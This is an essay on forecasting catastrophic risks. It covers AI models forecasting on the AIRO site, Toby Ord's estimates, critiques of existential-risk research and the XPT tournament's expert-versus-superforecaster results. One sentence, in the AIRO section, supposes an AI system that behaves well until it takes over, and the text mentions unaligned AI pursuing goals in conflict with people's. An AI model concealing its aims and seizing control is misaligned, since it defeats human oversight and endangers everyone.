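On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website where AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. It began with GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts.

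The table shows the first forecasts, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), beside the answers the institute's panel of human experts gave to similar questions in May and June. Here, "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| | AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
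| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models disagreed a good deal about the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which Opus 5 put at 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 7.5%. The models' median for 2100 is close to the 12% that AI specialists gave in the XPT and nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13%, although the questions differed somewhat and the forecasts were four years apart. So forecasters with similar scores on short-range questions can give very different estimates of a distant catastrophe.

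The models' records have the same main limit as those of human forecasters. The models' median forecasts imply a 0.01% chance in the first year but an average of almost 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, so nearly all the risk they forecast is further ahead than any forecasts that have been scored. Testing the models on past disasters won't help much, because their training data usually includes what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, describes an experiment in which asking models to pretend not to know an outcome was a poor substitute for real ignorance.

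Success in tournaments may even encourage habits that are useless for forecasting tail outcomes. According to the same review, 38% of the winning bots in one contest kept their forecasts within set limits, and the most successful winners did this more often than the rest. The limits make sense in a tournament, where one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. But a bot that never forecasts below 1% can't distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 0.005%.

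Copying existing forecasts could matter more for catastrophes than for elections. No market gives a trustworthy price for human extinction, but a model that searches the web will find published estimates from specialists, superforecasters and existential-risk analysts. If it mostly averages them, its forecast adds little to theirs. The four models also learned from much of the same text, so they are far from independent.

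AI forecasters have a real advantage over human teams because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. That could provide enough short-range questions with probabilities near 1% to check calibration at that level, which would be very expensive with human teams. AIRO also includes smaller harms, some of which may happen soon enough to score. Tim Harford suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that these might be informative about the larger risks. They will be if large AI disasters have the same causes as small ones, but no smaller incidents would precede a takeover by an AI system that had behaved well until then.

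Researchers at the institute are also testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, as Scott Alexander describes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). They can replay a saved game many times, or change one thing and see the effect. They aim to test forecasts about cause and effect, but replays could also show how often a rare disaster follows from a given position. The game has fixed rules, though. Alexander also notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

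## The case for relying on existential-risk analysts

Existential-risk analysts study whether a disaster could cause extinction or permanent collapse, and how likely that is compared with other disasters. They don't have the specialists' laboratories or the forecasters' scores, but the argument for relying on them is that almost no one else studies these questions.

### Why specialists may miss the worst case

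While researching *The Precipice*, Toby Ord was surprised to learn that nobody had a method for deflecting an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction. He explains in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that the proposed methods work only on smaller asteroids, which would cause local disasters. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has about a thousand times the mass of a 1-kilometre one, so changing its course is about a thousand times harder. Ord doesn't blame the engineers, since smaller impacts are far more likely. But someone worried about extinction may be reassured by work on asteroid deflection without realising that it doesn't cover asteroids big enough to cause extinction.

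Specialists may also be reluctant to consider the worst case. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. By the end only one still called it impossible, but the specialists remained unwilling to be quoted because they thought even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

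Computer models have a similar gap. Modellers build most of them to study ordinary conditions, so when a run produces a catastrophe, researchers can disagree about whether the result is a warning or a fault in the model.

Even specialists who study the worst case cover only some of the steps leading to it. Astronomers can say that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in about one in 1.5 million centuries, but not whether people could survive the following years on stored food. An analyst who takes on the whole question is also trespassing, in Ballantyne's sense, but she is at least looking for the steps that no field covers.

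Somebody also has to compare the hazards. A government with money for one new programme may have to choose between pandemic defences and better volcano monitoring, and neither a virologist nor a volcanologist can make that choice with expertise in their own field alone. Beard and colleagues agree that setting priorities requires numbers. Ord thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a book calling risks "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher.

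### Ord's estimates

The table gives Ord's estimates of the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. "Unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's. The last column comes from *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord's February 2024 talk, and shows which way he thought four of the risks had moved.

| Hazard | Estimate in 2020 | Change by 2024 |
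|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen human-made hazards | 1 in 30 | – |
| Other human-made hazards, such as permanent dystopias | 1 in 50 | – |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | – |
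| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | – |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 | – |

The low estimates of extinction risk from natural hazards are the best supported. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower than 1%. The same argument is nearly useless for the dangers of modern technology, because industrial society is only about two centuries old, and a record that short is compatible with a risk of 50% per century.

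Ord relied on judgement for human-made hazards. He reached his 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than themselves this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. He told Wiblin and colleagues that all the figures in the table are his own subjective estimates, which he kept separate from the scientific figures in the book. He also said that readers who follow his arguments need not feel compelled to accept these estimates.

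Ord's total of one in six also reflects his expectation that governments will respond as the dangers become obvious. If people carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the risk at one in three.

In the table's caption, Ord warned that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even that surprisingly precise. The factor of 3 may reflect only rounding, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of about 3.2. In conversation, Ord allowed for more uncertainty, saying that an estimate of 2% for AI would not be all that different from his 10%.

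Aird was also surprised that Ord rated unforeseen hazards 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. There is some reason to expect new dangers, since scientists discovered many of the known ones in the last hundred years. But it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish a 1 in 30 risk from a 1 in 300 risk.

By 2024, Ord thought the risk from nuclear war had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a donor that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He weighed the unexpectedly fast COVID-19 vaccines against weak spending on pandemic defences afterwards, and governments' new interest in the risks of AI against a race between the largest technology companies.

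Ord gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far. This is reasonable for such rough figures, but it makes them hard to test. A pandemic and the release of ChatGPT happened between the book and the talk, and neither gave him a clear reason to change the corresponding estimate.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

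Analysts have a stronger argument against very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the argument is much more likely than one in a billion to contain a hidden mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

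P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the figure in the report, P(not A) is the chance that its argument is flawed, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The case where the model is sound contributes 0.000001 × 0.99, or 0.99 in a million, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is flawed.

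Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left the contribution of one kind of lithium out of their model. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

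Ord and colleagues also discuss a safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Physicists had calculated a chance below two in a billion per year that it would create a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. It did have a flaw, because it relied on the survival of planets and stars through similar natural collisions, and nobody could have lived to observe the destruction of their own planet. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden any danger.

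As that example suggests, the overall estimate depends heavily on the risk if the model is flawed. The table varies that risk while holding the model's estimate at one in a million and the chance of a flaw at 1%.

| Risk if the model is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.09 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |

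Ord and colleagues concede that this is the hardest term to estimate. Someone who already fears the hazard can choose 1 in 10 and someone who doesn't can choose 1 in 100,000, which would make their totals differ almost a thousandfold. To choose sensibly, they need to ask what could cause the disaster if the model were wrong, and a specialist is usually the best person to ask. For example, dropping a pencil could end the world if everything we believe were mistaken, but a very low estimate is reasonable because nobody has a plausible account of how it would happen.

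A model's error could mean that the risk is lower than estimated, but there is very little room below an estimate that is already close to zero. The argument therefore works against tiny estimates but does not support large ones. If Ord's reasoning about AI is flawed, the true risk could easily be below 10%. The argument also applies to forecasters. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, and the chance that they had misunderstood something important was surely greater than that.

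Independent arguments can make a conclusion less vulnerable to a mistake in any one of them. Physicists first argued that any black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider would decay almost at once. They then argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, naturally produced ones would have destroyed certain stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. A mistake in the first argument would not invalidate the second.

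### A small field of like-minded people

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that existential-risk research is too narrow to be a good guide to policy. Both worked at institutes in the field, Cremer at the same one as Ord. Most of the field's researchers are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, very rich donors provide much of its money, and moral philosophers dominate at the highest levels.

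According to Cremer and Kemp, the most influential work also shares an outlook they call the "techno-utopian approach". It holds that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, and that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, even a billion years of sustainable and fair life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. So an analyst's values can affect her probability estimate, because they determine which futures she counts as catastrophes. A shared outlook also makes agreement within the field weaker evidence, as Goldman's argument about experts who follow one another implies.

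Cremer and Kemp think the search for hazards that could kill everyone favours speculation. Climate scientists' data limit which climate scenarios are plausible, but no comparable data can rule out a scenario about a machine that nobody has built. They warn that a field looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction".

Ord had answered a similar objection in his interview. Starting near zero and demanding proof may be a useful convention in scientific debate, he said, but it isn't how a rational person should estimate a probability. Many AI researchers expect machines to surpass people this century, so anyone who is almost certain that people would stay in control needs an argument too. Ord is right that a lack of data can't justify a number close to zero, but it also can't justify putting the chance of losing control at 20%, as he does, rather than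 2%. Most of the dispute is about starting points like these.

Part of the critique suggests that some estimates are too low. Cremer and Kemp complain that analysts usually consider hazards one at a time, although one disaster can set off another. For example, a volcanic eruption too small to appear on Ord's list might still disable systems that the whole world depends on.

They want a more diverse field, and citizens' assemblies to judge its policy proposals. Citizens should have a say in which risks are worth taking, but it is less clear that they would improve the probability estimates, because the public's answers depend so much on how a question is worded.

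### Where the numbers come from

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that existential risk is substantially lower than many leading analysts believe. His blog series *Exaggerating the risks* (2023) examines prominent estimates one at a time, including Joseph Carlsmith's on AI and Ord's on climate change and engineered pandemics.

The thirteenth part opens with Ord's remark that as biotechnology spreads, the people able to misuse it are more likely to include someone who wants to cause a worldwide catastrophe. This is a good reason to expect the risk to grow, but it is equally consistent with an estimate of 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000. Critics can also overreach. When Thorstad wrote that experts widely consider the biological risk low, a reader objected that he had cited only three groups, one of which was a panel convened by a member of another.

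*Critical review of The Precipice* (Fodor, 2020) shows how far apart two readers of the same arguments can end up. Fodor urges caution about claims of existential risk and quotes Ord's own advice not to exaggerate. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate of the risk from AI as 0.0005% by 2120, one twenty-thousandth of Ord's.

Beard and colleagues reviewed the methods behind published estimates of extinction and other global disasters. Of their 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. They rated individual opinion low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few of those who gave estimates said they had done any. Weak estimates also get repeated. For example, existential-risk researchers widely cite an estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt that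 is higher than most others and that many volcanologists consider pessimistic.

Specialists do not do much better in the review. Two groups of researchers estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

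Beard and colleagues recommend that experts give estimates, explain their reasons to one another, and then estimate again. The XPT did this on a large scale two years later.

### Is the ranking more reliable than the numbers?

Analysts can make a weaker claim, that Ord may have ranked the risks correctly even if all his figures are too high. A correct ranking would be enough to set many priorities. Hadshar observed that Ord and the XPT's superforecasters agreed on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, though not on the size of those risks.

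Ord and the superforecasters agree on the order of those three, but only loosely on the ratios. Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is about five times theirs. They disagree even on the order for engineered pandemics, which Ord considers 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters answered this question in a separate survey after the tournament and put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at about a seventh of the nuclear risk, so a funder choosing between the two causes would get opposite advice.

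Ranking rough estimates also introduces a bias called the optimizer's curse, in which the estimates at the top of a list tend to be too high. Suppose ten hazards each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one will be estimated at 1 in 100 and go to the top of her list, although it is no more dangerous than the others.

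Estimates for the hazards with the least evidence are likely to have the largest errors, and Ord agreed with Wiblin and colleagues that his highest estimates tend to be for the least precedented hazards. His explanation is that precedents provide the data that show a risk to be low. The optimizer's curse is a reason to lower his highest estimates, even though new hazards may well be the most dangerous. How far to lower them depends on the size of the errors, which nobody has been able to measure.

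## Does short-range accuracy carry over to distant catastrophes?

Superforecasters' defenders and critics disagree about whether skill at forecasting the next year extends to the rest of the century, and there is very little evidence either way. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* that most research on consistently good forecasters has used questions about events one to six months ahead. The longer-range studies mostly covered topics such as economic growth and defence spending, which are easier to predict because past data is plentiful. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the literature and found no good data on whether short-range skill helps at long range.

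Researchers designed the XPT partly to fill this gap. They asked the same people about the next two years and about 2100, so they could check whether those who were most accurate on the short-range questions held different views about the distant future from the rest.

### Who took part

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar's forum post and some others swap these two figures, but the institute's own count of experts by field adds up to 80: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate, and 15 "general" experts, who were existential-risk analysts.

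So the median for all 80 experts isn't the view of domain specialists. It mixes specialists with analysts, takes 40% of its answers from AI researchers, and counts a climate scientist's opinion of nuclear war as an expert opinion. The 15 analysts could only have had a limited effect, though. Even if they had given the 15 highest estimates, removing them would only move the median from midway between the 40th and 41st lowest answers to the 33rd. The medians for single hazards reflect specialist opinion better because they use only the specialists on that hazard, but a median of 12 people depends on just the sixth and seventh estimates.

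Specialists and analysts also overlapped socially. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that about 500 people had applied and the experts were a "convenience sample" of those willing to spend four months on the project. He suspected some of the most worried experts had stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. But three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks weren't real, so those who joined may have been more worried than other superforecasters.

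### Four stages of argument

Everyone had to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, and could answer more if they liked. The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, discussed the questions, and revised their forecasts.
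3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, who argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

At every stage, people had to explain their forecasts. The institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on the shorter-range questions. To reward persuasion, it also gave cash prizes to the people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful.

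### What they estimated

The table shows the final medians for 2100. For single hazards, "experts" means specialists on that hazard, and in the last row it means all the experts.

| | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | – | – | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
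| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Specialists and superforecasters agreed about natural causes. Before the tournament, Karger thought specialists might be more worried than superforecasters about everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. That can't be the whole explanation if the two groups agree about asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and both groups seem to have accepted such estimates, but they disagreed about risks with no comparable record.

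On nuclear war, the specialists' median was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and more than seven times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median, which is as rough here as it was for AI, puts the chance that a nuclear catastrophe ends in extinction at about 7% for the specialists and 2% for the superforecasters. So on nuclear extinction they disagreed mostly about whether people would survive a catastrophe, whereas on AI they disagreed mostly about whether the catastrophe would happen.

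People who were worried about one hazard also tended to be worried about the others. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. The pattern could also be reasonable if the hazards are linked, for example if better AI makes it easier to build biological weapons. If a general belief about fragility explains it, much of the gap between the groups comes from that belief rather than from their views on AI or nuclear weapons specifically, and learning more about either would do little to close it.

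The public's sensitivity to wording also raises doubts about how literally to take any of these percentages. Before people gave their far lower estimates of extinction risk, researchers showed them the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events, such as death by lightning. When a follow-up left out the rarest events, several people picked the lowest number still on the list. They probably meant "very unlikely" rather than any particular number. As of 2024 the institute hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters.

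Researchers use the figures anyway, because they have few other forecasts to use. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for forecasting biological catastrophe but warns that its forecasts aren't necessarily right. His results depend heavily on whether he uses the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

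### Paying people to predict each other

A bonus for being right about 2100 would arrive too late to motivate anyone, so the organisers also asked people to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded them for coming close. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups, and each forecaster guesses the other group's median forecast. Her prize depends on the squared distance between her guess and that median. If she guesses 2% and the median is 5%, her squared error is 0.0009, and she can find this out the next day.

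Karger and colleagues use an example to illustrate the idea that the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to think carefully oneself. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. An answer of zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If all of them say zero, none can gain by changing answer alone, so they can win without doing any work. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too, because any other answer loses the prize.

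This argument also assumes that people who work hard on a forecast expect others who do the same to reach the same answer. Participants in the XPT had good reason to doubt this, because experts and superforecasters could both work hard and still give estimates that differed by a factor of eight. A participant therefore had to predict how each group thinks as well as the risk itself. A superforecaster who believed that AI experts exaggerate would do best to guess a high number for them, even though she thought that number was wrong.

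Reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares. If nearly everyone underestimates the risk of pandemics, the one forecaster who realises this loses money by reporting what she believes. Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters have proved well calibrated on many subjects, so betting that they are biased is a poor strategy. That is a fair reply for elections, but applying it to extinction assumes that superforecasters are well calibrated there too, which is what the tournament was meant to test.

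Private knowledge causes a similar problem. Someone who has read an obscure article has no reason to use it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5% (0.9^50). This works for an article that one person can find and pass on, but less well for a virologist's sense of which mutations are plausible, which took her years to acquire.

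Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris a test in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon resolve. A third just gave their forecasts, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for matching the forecasts of a group of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. So reciprocal scoring seems to be a good substitute for ordinary scoring at short range, where ordinary scoring is also available. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues called such measures "silver-standard" and wanted to trust them only where they also helped to predict real outcomes.

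These weaknesses don't directly affect the medians in the table, which are people's own unpaid estimates, but they do affect another of the tournament's results. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This might mean that the more perceptive forecasters saw less danger, but it could also arise because someone with an unusually high estimate will probably assume that others partly share it, guess too high for them, and get a poor score whether or not her own estimate is right. Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 paper on the tournament that those most worried about AI did overestimate how worried other people were.

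### Why almost nobody changed their mind

Participants wrote more than five million words. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% at the first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts lowered their estimate, as the superforecasters moved slightly away from them. The experts' median was 12 times the superforecasters' at the first stage and about eight times at the end.

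Karger doesn't put much weight even on this limited convergence. News about AI safety during the tournament might have reassured the experts, regardless of what the superforecasters wrote. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, which makes changes between the first and last stages hard to interpret. He thinks those who left probably wouldn't have changed their minds much.

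It is odd that intelligent people who disagreed so much had so little effect on each other. An AI expert at 3% who thought superforecasters were exactly as reliable as she was might reasonably move to about 1%, the geometric mean of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. By staying at 3%, she shows that she trusts their judgment on this subject much less than her own, and the superforecasters evidently felt the same about hers.

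Karger and colleagues argue that the stalemate makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed than if they were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would. On this account, participants looked for confirmation more freely when their forecasts were less likely ever to be proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that people who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range.

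That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if the worried people were reasoning well. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people should make an extreme forecast for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2024. The finding also covers only the worried people, though superforecasters who dismissed the risk were just as unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

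The format may have been partly to blame. People argued by typing on an online platform, and nobody steered them towards the point on which they differed. Karger read the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." In one kind of exchange, an expert would base a forecast on Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster would object that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and they would get no further. Better organisation might have helped, but probably not enough, because AI sceptics and worriers in a later study spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still converged very little.

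### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

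Specialists did as well as superforecasters in this test, which covered subjects close to the hazards in dispute. That is disappointing for anyone who expected superforecasters to win, since the case for them rests on their tested record. The result is roughly in line with the 3% advantage over the average specialist that Leech and Yagudin found on infectious disease.

The typical member of each group did no better than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. A rule that always predicts no change will score well in every year without a catastrophe but will never predict one, so failing to beat it at short range is weak evidence against anyone's view of 2100.

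Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to the 84th percentile. This was far more than anyone could gain by choosing one group over the other. Weak evidence suggested that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend.

Although the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, their errors differed by field. Both expected too much progress in green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Both groups expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters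 expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on green technology but less accurate on AI. A tournament with more questions about either field could have produced a different winner.

### What a missing correlation can show

The institute then checked whether participants with more accurate short-range forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks through 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

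Thirty-eight questions are too few to reliably tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, which takes about 100 different questions according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. Many participants answered only some of the 38, and the questions weren't fully independent, since one surprise about AI affected several of them. Their scores must therefore contain a lot of luck, which makes correlations with those scores harder to detect.

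For example, suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimated risk is −0.3, so that better forecasters see less danger, and that luck accounts for 70% of the variation in scores. We should then expect to observe a correlation of −0.3 multiplied by the square root of 0.3, or about −0.16. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would miss the relationship more than four times in ten. Among the 80 experts alone, it would miss it about seven times in ten. A true correlation of −0.7 would almost certainly have shown up. The result is therefore good evidence against a close relationship between short-range skill and views of extinction, but a weaker one could easily have gone undetected.

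However, more questions of the same kind might not help much. Karger compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that their short-range forecasts were surprisingly similar. Two people who give the same answers about 2024 will get the same score, even if only one of them is right about 2100. Karger compares this to standing near the start of a curve that may be flat or exponential, where the two shapes still look almost the same. To tell which group forecasts better, researchers need questions that will resolve soon and on which the groups disagree, and the tournament had few of those.

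### A larger test on nuclear war

The XPT had only 12 nuclear specialists, so a few unusual volunteers could have produced the gap between them and the superforecasters. The 2024 study by Williams and colleagues had 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters. Its main question was how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

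The researchers wrote to 514 specialists and advertised through professional organisations. To get a range of opinion, they asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risks and two who would largely disagree. Specialists needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Instead of debating for four months, participants filled in two surveys a few months apart, and only three of the 151 dropped out between them. Participants earned $525 on average. The median specialist spent about seven and a half hours on the surveys and the median superforecaster about 13, so haste doesn't explain the superforecasters' lower figures.

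The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Members of the public, originally recruited through Facebook advertisements, gave 10%. The gap between specialists and superforecasters therefore does not come only from who joined the XPT, although the new sample included very few people from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

The study also covered events that might lead to a nuclear war. The specialists gave a 5% chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1.8%. The typical participant thought such a conflict would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. If so, raising the probability of conflict from 1.8% to 5% increases the overall risk by only about 6%, whereas the specialists' estimate of that risk was five times the superforecasters'. Most of the gap must come from other routes to war, or from different views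 of how well deterrence works.

The two groups agreed much more about what to do. The specialists thought that six policies, including a secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states, would together cut the risk by 50%, and the superforecasters thought 42%. A government could therefore use either group's judgment to decide how to spend a fixed nuclear safety budget, but it would still have to choose between their risk estimates of 5% and 1% to decide how large that budget should be.

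The superforecasters' answers in the two studies are hard to reconcile. In the XPT, their median chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was about 1.8%. Spread evenly, that is 0.063% a year, or 1.3% over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045. Yet in 2024 superforecasters gave only 1% for more than 10 million deaths over those years, a far smaller toll that any war killing a tenth of humanity would exceed. The specialists gave the milder disaster a higher chance, 5%, compared with the roughly 2.5% implied by their XPT figure for the same years. The two studies used different people, and the XPT began four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when fears of nuclear war may have been higher. Even so, the mismatch suggests that a superforecaster's 1% could easily have been 2% or 3% in another survey.

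Specialists have given much higher figures in the past. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 specialists, whose median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but that barely counts against them, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. In Philip Tetlock's surveys of 1988 and 1997, specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 50 years at 29% and non-specialists at 30%. Specialist knowledge evidently had little effect on those estimates, as one would expect if the risk depends mostly on the decisions of a few leaders whom nobody can predict well.

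### What 2030 could settle

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. They cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the share of electricity from sun and wind, spending on computer research, and employment in rich countries. These questions will test forecasts made eight years ahead, whereas most of the superforecasters' reputation comes from forecasts made one to six months ahead. If the people who did best in 2024 also do best in 2030, that will be evidence that skill lasts over several years. Luck will also affect the scores less once more questions have resolved, so a moderate correlation between accuracy and views on extinction should be easier to detect.

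The groups disagree sharply about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Suppose someone initially thinks each figure is equally likely to be right. If Bostrom does affirm it, her confidence in the experts' figure should rise from 50% to 90%. If he doesn't, her confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise only to 52%, so that outcome would tell her almost nothing about which figure is right.

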